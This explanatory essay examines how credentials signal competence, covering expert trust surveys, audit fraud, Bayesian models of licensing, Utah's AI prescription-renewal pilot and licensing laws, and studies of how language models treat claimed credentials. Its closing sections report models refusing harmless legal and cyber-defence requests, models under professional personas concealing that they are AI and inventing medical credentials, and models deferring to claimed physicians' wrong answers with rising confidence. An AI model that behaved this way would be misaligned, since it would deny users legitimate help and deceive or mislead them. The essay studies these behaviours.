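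Güngör and colleagues chose abortion because most people already had an opinion on it, and they acknowledge that on a less contested topic, qualifications might matter more than agreement. Their study also measures how people respond to an expert they disagree with, not whether they distrust the institution that issued her credential. Disagreement and distrust could be connected if people guess an expert's politics from the kind of institution she belongs to. *How the public evaluates various sources of scientific information* (Hubner, Lerner and Shulman, 2026) found that people saw academic scientists and public health experts as more liberal, but did not see medical doctors as leaning either way. An academic may therefore lose some trust just by giving her job title, whereas a doctor may lose it only when she states an opinion.

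### Populists and conservatives

Survey researchers have tested whether distrust of experts in general leads people to ignore particular experts. For *Do Populists Listen to Expertise?*, Peresman, Larsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 7,500 people in the United States, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic. They measured populism as a combination of faith in ordinary people, hostility to elites and a tendency to see politics as a struggle between good and evil.

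Among the most populist quarter of respondents, 62% trusted scientists, compared with 87% of the least populist quarter. The gap was much wider in relative terms for the national government, which was trusted by 8% of the most populist quarter and 47% of the least populist. Yet few people in either group (8% and 12%) thought it acceptable for politicians to support policies that contradict experts. Populists seem to want experts to have influence but doubt the current experts.

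Peresman and colleagues had each respondent read expert advice on four topics: climate policy, immigration, treatment for a child who identifies as transgender, and whether to give birth at home or in hospital. They varied which side the advice took, how well the expert argued for it, and whether a government body or independent experts also backed it. The most populist people accepted the advice less readily than the least populist, by an estimated 0.44 points on a five-point scale. A stronger argument raised acceptance by 0.22 points, and populists responded to it about as much as everyone else. Backing from independent experts added only 0.05 points, and backing from a government body had no detectable effect.

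Populists were also more likely to think the advice was politically biased. Statistically, this suspicion accounted for about 97% of the link between populism and lower acceptance, which suggests that populists doubt experts' honesty or values more than their ability. But they also judged the arguments more harshly, which accounted for about 77% of the same link, so the two explanations largely overlap. People may also reject advice first and call it biased afterwards. Populism was clearly linked to rejection on three of the four topics in the Netherlands and on none in Britain.

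American conservatives similarly distrust experts but still respond to expert labels. *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Rodrigo Reyes Cordova asked 1,054 American adults to rate the accuracy of four claims attributed to a specialist, an unspecified scientist or nobody. Conservatives reported less trust than liberals in every kind of expert, though the gap was smaller for economists and agricultural scientists than for sociologists and environmental scientists.

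Despite this, conservatives found the claim that humans cause climate change more accurate when it came from an environmental or agricultural scientist than when it had no source. The attribution made no difference to liberals, perhaps because they already believed the claim. The expert's field also had no consistent effect, even though conservatives had said they trusted some fields more than others. The sample was not representative of the country, and naming an expert had a clear effect for only two of the four claims.

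The scientist's title influenced conservatives no less than it influenced liberals in the climate result. If conservatives doubted that scientific training separates people who know about the climate from people who don't, the title should have influenced them less. The result therefore suggests that they thought the scientists competent, and that their low general trust reflects some other doubt. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (2025) similarly found that Republicans considered panels of experts less legitimate judges of online content than Democrats did, but still preferred them to panels of ordinary people.

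The surveys are compatible with the findings of Güngör and colleagues. Peresman and colleagues compared people with different attitudes to elites, and the effect of populism remained after controlling for respondents' own opinions on the topics. Güngör and colleagues varied whether the expert agreed with the reader, and found that agreement mattered even though most participants recognised good qualifications. A populist who agreed with a doctor might therefore trust her more than a non-populist who disagreed with her, but neither study reports that comparison.

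### Auditors who worked for the plants they audited

Researchers can tell whether people are right to doubt an issuer's honesty only if they can check the issuer's verdicts. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. In effect, the auditor was the issuer, the factory was the holder and the regulator was the recipient.

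The auditors had credentials of their own. Each team needed members with relevant degrees and a certificate from the regulator. It had to renew the certificate every two years and could lose it for a false report. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency got more work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

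To find out how false the reports were, Duflo and colleagues sent engineers to repeat the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Even if the auditors passed every compliant factory, only about 44% of the factories they passed were within the limit, hardly more than the 41% of all factories.

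The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to about half of them. A central fund paid these auditors a flat fee high enough to cover the cost of the work. Engineers rechecked a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate auditors also earned more.

Across all pollutants, audits under the old system showed 28.8 percentage points more readings within the limit than the engineers' checks did. The reform cut these false passes by 23.4 points, or about 80%. Under the old system, about 56% of all readings were really within the limit, and a pass raised that chance to at most 66%. Under the reform, about 62% were within the limit, and a pass could raise the chance to as high as 92%. Factories in the reformed half also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

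Some audit firms worked under both the existing and the reformed system, and they too reported higher pollution under the reformed one. They could therefore measure pollution accurately when they had a reason to, so the main problem was dishonesty, which more training would not have solved. Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced most of the parts together. They argue that the parts depended on one another, since a factory could still have bribed its auditor without rechecks, and lenient auditors would still have won more business if they had not been randomly assigned.

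The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality. This was reasonable, but it meant that a factory with low emissions got no benefit from an honest report.

### How one bad holder discredits others

A patient cannot recheck a licensing body's decisions, but she can learn something about the body from how well the people it licenses perform. Suppose her trust in it is 0.50 before she meets any of them. As before, seeing that the pharmacist has a licence lowers her trust to 0.40, because a worthless body would grant more licences than a sound one.

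The pharmacist then gives her a wrong answer. People with a sound licence answer 12.2% of questions wrongly, and people with a worthless one 29.5%. Using the unrounded 0.405 for her trust, it falls again to

0.405 × 0.122 / (0.405 × 0.122 + 0.595 × 0.295) = 0.22

One mistake has almost halved the patient's trust in the issuer. This affects how she sees every other pharmacist with the same licence, because the licence's value depends on the body that granted it. Before the mistake, she would have put a second licensed pharmacist's chance of being competent at 0.46. Now she puts it at 0.38, although the second pharmacist has done nothing wrong. Her estimate for an unlicensed man is still 0.30, so the second pharmacist's advantage over him has fallen by half.

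| Trust in the issuer at the start | After seeing one licence | After its holder makes one mistake | Estimate for a second holder before the mistake | Estimate for a second holder after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

A patient who is almost certain that the issuer is sound blames the pharmacist and thinks no worse of anyone else. A patient who already distrusts the issuer gave its licences little credit, so their trust in other holders can't fall much. Other holders lose the most trust when the patient's trust in the issuer is between these extremes, and they lose slightly more when it starts at 0.90 than at 0.50. An issuer that most people trust, but not completely, therefore has good reason to worry about a single incompetent holder.

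Correct answers restore a patient's trust in the issuer slowly. Each one multiplies the odds that the issuer is sound by 0.878/0.705, or about 1.25, while a wrong answer multiplies them by 0.122/0.295, or about 0.41. To make up for one wrong answer, the patient needs correct answers from four other pharmacists whom they already know to be licensed.

Trust in the issuer also falls further when mistakes come from several people rather than one. If a second licensed pharmacist makes a mistake, trust falls from 0.22 to 0.07. If the same pharmacist makes a second mistake instead, it falls only to 0.17, because the patient was already fairly sure that this pharmacist was incompetent, and even a sound issuer licenses some incompetent people.

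These figures apply to a pharmacist the patient happened to meet. A newspaper report of a pharmacist's mistake is much weaker evidence, because reporters go looking for mistakes. If a sound issuer had 10,000 holders, about one in eight of their answers would still be wrong, so reporters would have plenty to find. Someone who loses faith in every pharmacist after reading one such story is treating it like the result of a random check.

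How the issuer responds to the mistake is also evidence of whether it is sound. Suppose a sound issuer would discipline a holder after such a mistake 80% of the time, and a worthless one only 20% of the time. If the patient learns that the issuer has acted, her trust rises from 0.22 to 0.53, higher than before she met the pharmacist. If she learns that it did nothing, her trust falls to 0.07. An issuer that disciplines holders in secret to protect its reputation gains no trust by doing so and may lose some, because a patient who hears of the mistake but not the punishment may conclude that it did nothing.

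## Can an examination or a licence do for an AI system what it does for a person?

Even if the issuer examines candidates well and honestly, a licence can mean little when its holder is of a new kind, such as an AI system. A pharmacy examination lasts a few hours and covers a small part of the job. Patients can rely on the result because they assume that people who can answer hard questions about drugs can nearly always do the easier parts of the work. They also assume that the pharmacist sat the examination herself, practised under supervision before she practised alone, and may lose her licence or be sued if she harms someone.

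An AI system may lack the traits that make examinations and licences useful for people. It can do hard tasks and fail at easy ones, and it has no career to lose. Its developer can update it overnight, and companies can run thousands of copies under different instructions.

### Abilities that go together in people

An examination tests a sample of a candidate's abilities, and the people who rely on it infer the rest from what they know about people. They assume, for example, that someone who can explain how kidney disease changes the dose of a blood thinner can also read a label. This kind of inference doesn't always work for language models. Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, worked out who was playing where after some soccer players swapped positions, but failed a puzzle with almost the same wording.

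That example comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), which first measured how people generalise from a model's answers. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The 18,972 examples cover 79 tasks, from law and literature to logic puzzles.

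When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate, but the changes that did occur followed patterns. A wrong answer changed minds more often than a right one, and a mistake in chemistry was likely to lower expectations about metabolism. A small language model trained on the examples distinguished pairs that changed someone's mind from pairs that didn't 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right.

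These habits can make a better model do worse in practice. Suppose one model answers every arithmetic question correctly but no other questions. A second is just as good at arithmetic and can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. A user might conclude that the first model can only do arithmetic and that the second can do all of mathematics. If she then gives the first model only arithmetic questions and the second equal numbers of all three kinds, the first makes no mistakes and the second gets a third of its questions wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove that for any two models like these, as long as neither is right or wrong about everything, some pattern of use makes the better one do worse.

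To see whether this happens with real models, they scored eight models current in 2023 on how well people's predicted expectations matched what each model got right. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1, for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. For a user who insists on being 99% sure, the model's wrong answers count 99 times as much as its right ones. GPT-4 then had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392.

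This reversal is easy to exaggerate. At the 99% setting, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. Both scores mean that people gave the model a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it was about to fail. The score also doesn't account for GPT-4 failing fewer questions, and it uses predicted beliefs rather than actual decisions. The similarity of all eight models' scores is more worrying, because it means people could not foresee a strong model's mistakes any better than a weak one's, and they have more reason to stop checking for mistakes when the model is strong.

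An examination can also fail to predict how well a system will help patients, because patients have to use it themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. They randomly assigned some people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024, and let the rest use any source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the people who chose their own sources.

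Bean and colleagues attribute the loss to the conversations, in which some users left out important symptoms and some did not take up a correct suggestion. Neither scores on standard medical tests nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. Human doctors learn to draw a history out of a vague patient during years on the wards, so examiners can leave much of that skill out of a written exam. Newer models may be better at asking for what the patient has left out, but only another trial with real users would show whether they are.

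A patient also learns little from a written examination that nearly every AI system passes. Suppose 30% of systems can advise patients well. If 98% of those pass, and so do 90% of the others, a pass raises the probability that a system is competent only from 30% to 32%. The same examination could still be useful for judging people, because a person who can't do the job is much more likely to fail it than a system that can't.

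### A residency for software

An AI system could be required to complete supervised practice as well as pass examinations, as doctors are. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and his co-authors have proposed licensing AI much as doctors and nurses are licensed. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the university, describes how this might work for a model in a rural clinic that has lost its physicians. The model would have to score at least as high as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialist examinations. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, like a resident.

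The median is a higher standard than people have to meet, since half of the human candidates score below it. But if most models can meet it, the task of separating good systems from bad ones falls almost entirely to the supervised period. How well it does this depends on how many cases the supervisors see, how varied the cases are, and what counts as a failure.

Utah has started something like this supervised period without the examination. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to suspend particular rules for a company so the state can watch how a new product performs. In October 2025 the office signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The chatbot checks the patient's identity, compares a photograph of the pill bottle with a national prescription database, and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It can renew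 an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of doctor review. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

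If the doctors found no mistakes in the first 250 cases, the true rate of mistakes could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. If they found none in all 1,250, the limit would be about 0.24%. That is reassuring for renewals in general but not for any one drug, because Doctronic's list has about 190 medicines, and 250 cases is little more than one per medicine. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be a much stronger test than the one in the agreement.

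The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often the doctor agrees with the AI, but sets no pass mark. In a later pilot, run by a company called Legion, doctors must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. A system that agrees with doctors 97% of the time in the long run would have about a one in eight chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second.

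However, matching doctors' decisions is a poor measure when nearly every request should be approved. If doctors would approve 995 of every 1,000 renewals, a program that approved everything would very probably pass both stages without catching a problem. Doctronic's agreement guards against this by requiring separate figures for approvals and refusals, so a program that approved everything would have no refusals to report. So far, the opposite fault seems more common. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told the Associated Press that Doctronic had been overly cautious and had often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

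Before the pilot began, the main evidence for Doctronic's system was the company's own study. It compared the system with doctors on 500 urgent-care consultations and found the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. Even if those figures are right, diagnosing a new illness is a different task from noticing that a patient should no longer take an old medicine. Bressman argues that Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch.

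### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which oversees doctors' licences in the state, learned about the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026 the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, because doses need adjusting, side effects appear and new medicines interact with old ones. A patient who keeps renewing without being reassessed might stay on the wrong treatment for years.

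The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that doctors were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that the AI had to ask about the things the board had listed. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The response also reminded the board that the board's role was advisory, and invited it to look at the data as they came in.

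The board compares the chatbot with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every renewal. In its proposal, Doctronic compares it with what the company says clinicians often do, which is to renew without any contact with the patient or after a standard set of questions. If the company is right about ordinary practice, a chatbot that asks the questions every time could be an improvement even if it is worse than a careful doctor. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told AP that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical situation has changed. He also said that the list of drugs includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer. Settling the matter would require comparing what happens to patients after each kind of renewal.

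Utah does not have that comparison yet. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself judged that the cases where the system and the doctors disagreed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit to later phases.

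In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal, according to AP, and Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme. By then the state had removed several medicines from the list over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats. The agreement ran for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to another 12. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still counted Doctronic among the state's pilots.

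Utah has meanwhile added more ambitious pilots, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One company's AI will draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, another's will renew prescriptions, and a third's will prescribe certain acne medicines, which goes beyond renewing what a doctor has already chosen. The state has also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*) and signed agreements with two large health systems that will test AI tools and report their findings. These changes partly answer the objection that the state was relying on companies to assess themselves.

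### Who answers for a mistake

A doctor who renews prescriptions carelessly risks her livelihood, which gives her a reason to be careful even about things the examination didn't cover. An AI system has no livelihood, so only a person or a company can face such a threat.

In Utah, responsibility falls mainly on the company, Doctronic. The state's licensing division has promised not to enforce the rules against unlicensed practice while the company keeps to their agreement, but the state has not licensed the system. The division makes a similar promise to the doctor whose name appears on a prescription renewal, so she does not have to fear for her licence as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A patient who is harmed can still sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance.

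The state also tried to keep the agreement from becoming a credential. It expressly declined to endorse the company's technology and required Doctronic to get permission before mentioning the agreement in advertising. Bressman thinks Utah has still given a medical licence to something that isn't human, "whether or not we want to call it that". He has a point, since a patient who hears that the state allows a chatbot to renew prescriptions will probably assume that someone has found it competent.

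It can also be hard to say which company should answer for a mistake. As Penn LDI notes, one company may build a model, a second may adapt it for medicine, and others may add plug-ins. Each could blame another for a wrong dose.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, would solve this by licensing one company for each service. Its model law, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), creates a new type of healthcare provider, a company that operates clinical AI. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on the institute's template. Iowa's *HSB766* gives the licence to "a corporate or legal entity", as the template does.

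Under the model law, a company normally starts with a two-year provisional licence. To get a full one, it must show that its system performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider in the same specialty. The company needs malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, a bond of at least $50,000 and a doctor as medical director. It must report its results every year, and the state can suspend the licence if they get worse.

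Other provisions weaken the licence as evidence of competence. If the state takes too long over an application, usually more than 90 days, an applicant that swears it meets the minimum requirements automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days. If the sound issuer from the worked example missed its deadline for a fifth of applicants and had to license them all, the estimated probability that a holder is competent would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Any general rule that significantly restricts these companies needs six votes on a nine-member advisory board, so four members can block it. The law also caps damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, when the state knows least about the system.

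The Cicero Institute argues that people will use medical AI whatever legislators do, that rural patients are already suffering from a shortage of doctors, and that someone harmed by an unregulated app has no insurer to claim from. The last argument is strong for systems that prescribe. But the model law would leave many consumer apps unlicensed. It exempts AI that only gives information, and AI that suggests a diagnosis or treatment for a non-urgent condition, as long as the user is expected to decide what to do.

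The American Medical Association took the opposite position in November 2026, when it announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. It supports AI as a tool for doctors. It objected to Utah's pilot on the grounds that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes", and its chief executive, John Whyte, warned of serious risks to patients and physicians if AI works without a physician's input. Doctors' groups also fear that a chatbot could miss subtle warning signs, such as a rash that a patient mentions in passing, or that people with addictions could manipulate it. Nurses and physicians quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, from the American trade union AFT, add that licensing AI would weaken protections for patients and the human relationships that good care depends on.

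Adam Meier, Cicero's director for health policy, says the resistance comes mainly from doctors and other health workers who fear for their incomes. Doctors do have an interest in the outcome, but so do the companies, and knowing this doesn't help a patient judge whether a chatbot will notice her rash.

A state could fully follow both the AMA's policy and Cicero's model law, because the law doesn't make anything a physician. The dispute is over whether an AI system may treat a patient without a doctor reviewing the case. Neither a ban on the title "physician" nor a new title for the company would settle that.

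### A holder that does not stay the same

A human licence can last for decades because its holder changes slowly. Doctronic promises to update its system regularly and train it further on clinical outcomes, but the phases of its plan are based on the number of patients, regardless of how the system has changed. The system that doctors check in the first phase may therefore differ from the one that works with little review in the third.

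Most updates probably do no harm, but small risks add up. In the worked example, ten correct answers in a row raised the estimate of competence from 0.30 to 0.98. Suppose each update has a 10% chance of changing a system so much that its past answers are no longer evidence of its competence. The estimate then falls to 0.91 after one untested update and to 0.54 after ten.

Cicero's model law tries to deal with this. For two years, a company must keep a record of every version it uses, including the instructions it gives the model, so that investigators can reconstruct how the system treated a particular patient. But the rule exempts components that the company can't inspect, such as general-purpose language models from other developers. In many products, such a model would do most of the reasoning. The record would then include the company's instructions but not which version of the model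 received them.

Because an AI system can be copied, it could be judged on far more cases than a single doctor. Few doctors treat enough patients for their own death rates to show how good they are. Doctronic told Utah that its general chat service handles tens of thousands of people a day. If every copy of a system ran the same version under the same instructions, their results could be pooled, and a problem too rare to show up in any one doctor's career might become visible within weeks. Someone would have to track what happened to the patients, and the developer would have to leave the system unchanged long enough to collect the results.

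Copying an AI system also copies its mistakes. An incompetent pharmacist harms her own customers, whereas a model that misjudges a drug interaction may do so in every pharmacy that uses it. Asking a second copy for its opinion is little help, because it is likely to make the same mistake. Withdrawing the licence is also harder. If a state suspends one doctor, her patients can go to another, but a region that depends on one AI system may have nowhere else to send its patients. Cicero's model law requires each company to have a plan for closing down, including transferring patients' data within 72 hours, but it can't guarantee that another provider will be available.

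### One model, several biographies

Even without an update, a company can change how a model behaves by giving it different instructions. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested how this affects whether a model reveals that it is an AI, which is a basic form of honesty. He instructed sixteen freely downloadable models to act as a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician, and asked them questions such as how they had acquired their knowledge. For comparison, he asked the same questions with no instructions, and with instructions to be a helpful AI assistant.

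The models revealed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no professional role, but in only 36.2% when they had one. They revealed it in 60.1% of answers as financial advisers and 24.0% as neurosurgeons. When the neurosurgeons answered the first question, the rate was only 3.8%. One of them claimed credentials that nobody had issued, describing medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

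A model's size was a poor guide to how often it disclosed, and so was its behaviour in another role. For some models, the disclosure rate differed by 55 percentage points or more between the financial adviser and neurosurgeon roles. An issuer that tested a model as a plain assistant would therefore learn little about how honestly it describes itself in a clinic's app.

Diep invited these answers by telling the model that it was a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience and never asking it directly whether it was an AI. He used only one wording for each role, and he measured what the models wrote rather than whether anyone believed it. A second experiment suggests that the behaviour is fairly easy to change. Adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise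 honesty raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was roleplaying lowered it to 12.4%.

States have long punished people who pretend to be doctors, and they have begun to apply the same idea to software. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 489, has let the state's licensing boards act against companies whose AI systems use titles or phrases that falsely imply a healthcare licence. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine took action over a chatbot the same year. Cicero's model law would also forbid companies from claiming a licence they don't have, so Cicero and the law's critics agree on this point.

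Utah requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI before it discusses a renewal, and to mark AI renewals so that pharmacists can recognise them. Cicero's model law goes further for systems that work without routine human oversight, requiring patients to acknowledge that they are receiving care from an AI provider "licensed by" the state. This accurately tells patients what the provider is, but it also shows them a credential just as they decide how closely to check the advice. In a study by Wischnewski and colleagues, a certificate made participants slightly less vigilant.

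A false claim to a licence is only easy to expose if people can check it. A patient can look up a doctor's name in a state register. To check a chatbot the same way, she would need a register that lists the product, its version and the instructions it runs under, as well as proof that the chatbot on her screen is the one in the register.

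## How do AI systems respond to the credentials people present?

A chatbot can't see who is typing, so if a user says she is a pharmacist, it has only her word for it. The claim could affect both how much weight the model gives her opinions and whether it agrees to help her. Researchers have mostly tested these effects separately, and a title seems to increase the weight given to a user's opinions much more than the model's willingness to help.

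### When a physician favours an answer

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested eleven freely downloadable models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, one in algebra, one in law and two in medicine. Each model saw every question in nine versions, starting afresh each time. One version contained only the question, and the other eight added a line saying, without giving a reason, that someone of a certain rank favoured a certain answer. In medicine the ranks were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician, and each endorsed the right answer in one version and a wrong answer in another.

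Mammen and colleagues' clearest case is a small version of DeepSeek-R1 tested on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On its own, the model got 54.3% right. Its accuracy rose by 38.1 percentage points when a physician supported the right answer and fell by 35.6 points when a physician supported a wrong one.

| Who favours an answer | Accuracy when that person is right | Accuracy when that person is wrong |
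|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.543 | 0.543 |
| First-year student | 0.416 | 0.524 |
| Third-year student | 0.494 | 0.510 |
| Chief resident | 0.659 | 0.450 |
| Board-certified physician | 0.924 | 0.187 |

The model did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer than when nobody did. Two of Google's Gemma models also chose the right answer less often when a first-year student endorsed it, and slightly more often when the student endorsed a wrong one. They seem to have treated a student's endorsement as evidence against an answer, which makes sense only if students do worse than guessing.

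The large fall when the physician is wrong isn't by itself a sign of bias. Suppose physicians get 90% of such questions right and spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. A physician is then 27 times as likely to back an option if it is right as if one of the others is (0.9 divided by 0.1/3). A rational recipient might give her own answer a 54% chance of being right and each of the others about 15%. If a physician backs one of the others, its chance rises to 83%, and she should switch. If a student who is right 40% of the time backs it, its chance rises only to 27%, and she should keep her own answer. She will adopt some of the physicians' wrong answers because she can't tell which ones are wrong.

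Whether DeepSeek-R1 gains from deferring depends on how often the physician is right. If that probability is r, the model's accuracy is

0.924r + 0.187(1 − r)

This is better than the 0.543 the model scores alone whenever r is above about 0.48. If r is 0.9, the model would score 0.85 but could score 0.90 by copying the physician, so it deferred slightly too little.

The calculation assumes that the physician's title is genuine, but anyone can type a title in a chat. If only half of the people described as physicians really were, and the rest guessed, their answers would be right 57.5% of the time. The endorsed option's chance of being correct would then rise only to 42%, slightly above the 37% for the recipient's own answer. A rational recipient should therefore give much less weight to a claimed title than to a verified one.

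Mammen and colleagues also measured confidence using entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer options. When a physician backed a wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate but more confident, with its entropy falling by 0.261. A hospital that sent only the model's uncertain answers to a human reviewer would probably miss more of these errors.

A doctor who tells the model her diagnosis and then asks for a second opinion has a similar problem. When the doctor was wrong, the model gave the correct diagnosis 54% of the time if it hadn't been given hers and 19% of the time if it had. Both figures would probably be lower in practice, because doctors make more of their mistakes on hard cases. But the gap is a good reason for her to get the model's diagnosis before sharing her own.

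The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Mammen and colleagues also read each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, without letting it write out any reasoning. Their finding that reasoning models were no more resistant than others is therefore weak evidence of how those models behave in normal use. Some of the changes also came from adding any line at all. For example, Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy on MedQA rose by 18 percentage points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. A version in which the endorser had no stated rank would have helped to separate the effect of rank from that of the extra line.

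In a further test, Mammen and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on answers written in an expert's style with its activity on answers written in a schoolchild's style. They then subtracted the difference from the model's activity while it answered questions. When a physician had endorsed a wrong answer, this moved accuracy back towards its level without the endorsement. The models therefore seem to represent expertise in a way that covers both writing style and titles. The subtraction is a crude remedy, because a model that ignored physicians would also lose the accuracy it gains when they are right.

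### When a user states a role and asks for help

Lawyers often run small models on their own computers to keep case files confidential, and guides to using AI commonly advise people to state their role. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested how stating a legal role affects refusals. They gave four small models 1,000 harmless requests that sound as if they might be harmful, on topics such as violence and illegal conduct, with and without a stated legal role. The table shows how often each model refused without a role and with a claimed position at a supreme court.

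| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% → 13.2% | 16.8% → 46.9% | 16.5% → 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% → 21.8% | 6.3% → 12.7% | 4.0% → 7.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% → 12.2% | 1.4% → 25.1% | 1.9% → 3.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% → 2.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

The court position raised refusals in Llama, Gemma and Apertus in every language, while Qwen3 hardly refused anything with or without it. Kucherenko and colleagues tested the claim to be a defence lawyer only in English, where it raised refusals in the same three models to between 11% and 15%. The court position had a larger effect than the lawyer claim on Llama and Gemma but not on Apertus, so a grander title doesn't always lead to more refusals.

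Kucherenko and colleagues then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. Adding the court position raised Llama's refusal rate in English from 18.8% to 69.0% and Apertus's in French from 1.1% to 19.3%. Gemma refused almost none of the paragraphs with or without it, so its results on the harmless requests didn't hold for this task.

Authority may not have caused the refusals. Rewording the claim gave similar results, but Kucherenko and colleagues didn't test a role unrelated to the law, such as a baker's. Mentioning courts may instead make a request about violence look more like a request about a crime.

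Mammen and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on MedQA rose from 31% to 94% when a physician supported the right answer. The model can therefore give great weight to the title of someone offering an opinion and still become less helpful when the person asking has a title.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in cybersecurity. It analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of requests that stated the student was authorised to do the work and 11.6% of the others, or 12.2% overall.

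Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when they were asking for something sensitive. To check this, Campbell and colleagues removed the statement of authorisation from the requests that had one, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Most of the gap in refusal rates therefore seems to come from the statement itself. Judging by the overall rates, only about 6% of requests contained one, so the estimates are rough. The refusal count also includes vague answers that left out useful detail.

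The models refused most often on tasks where defenders probably needed the most help. For example, they refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack. High refusal rates have continued with newer models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were encountering them across the leading models.

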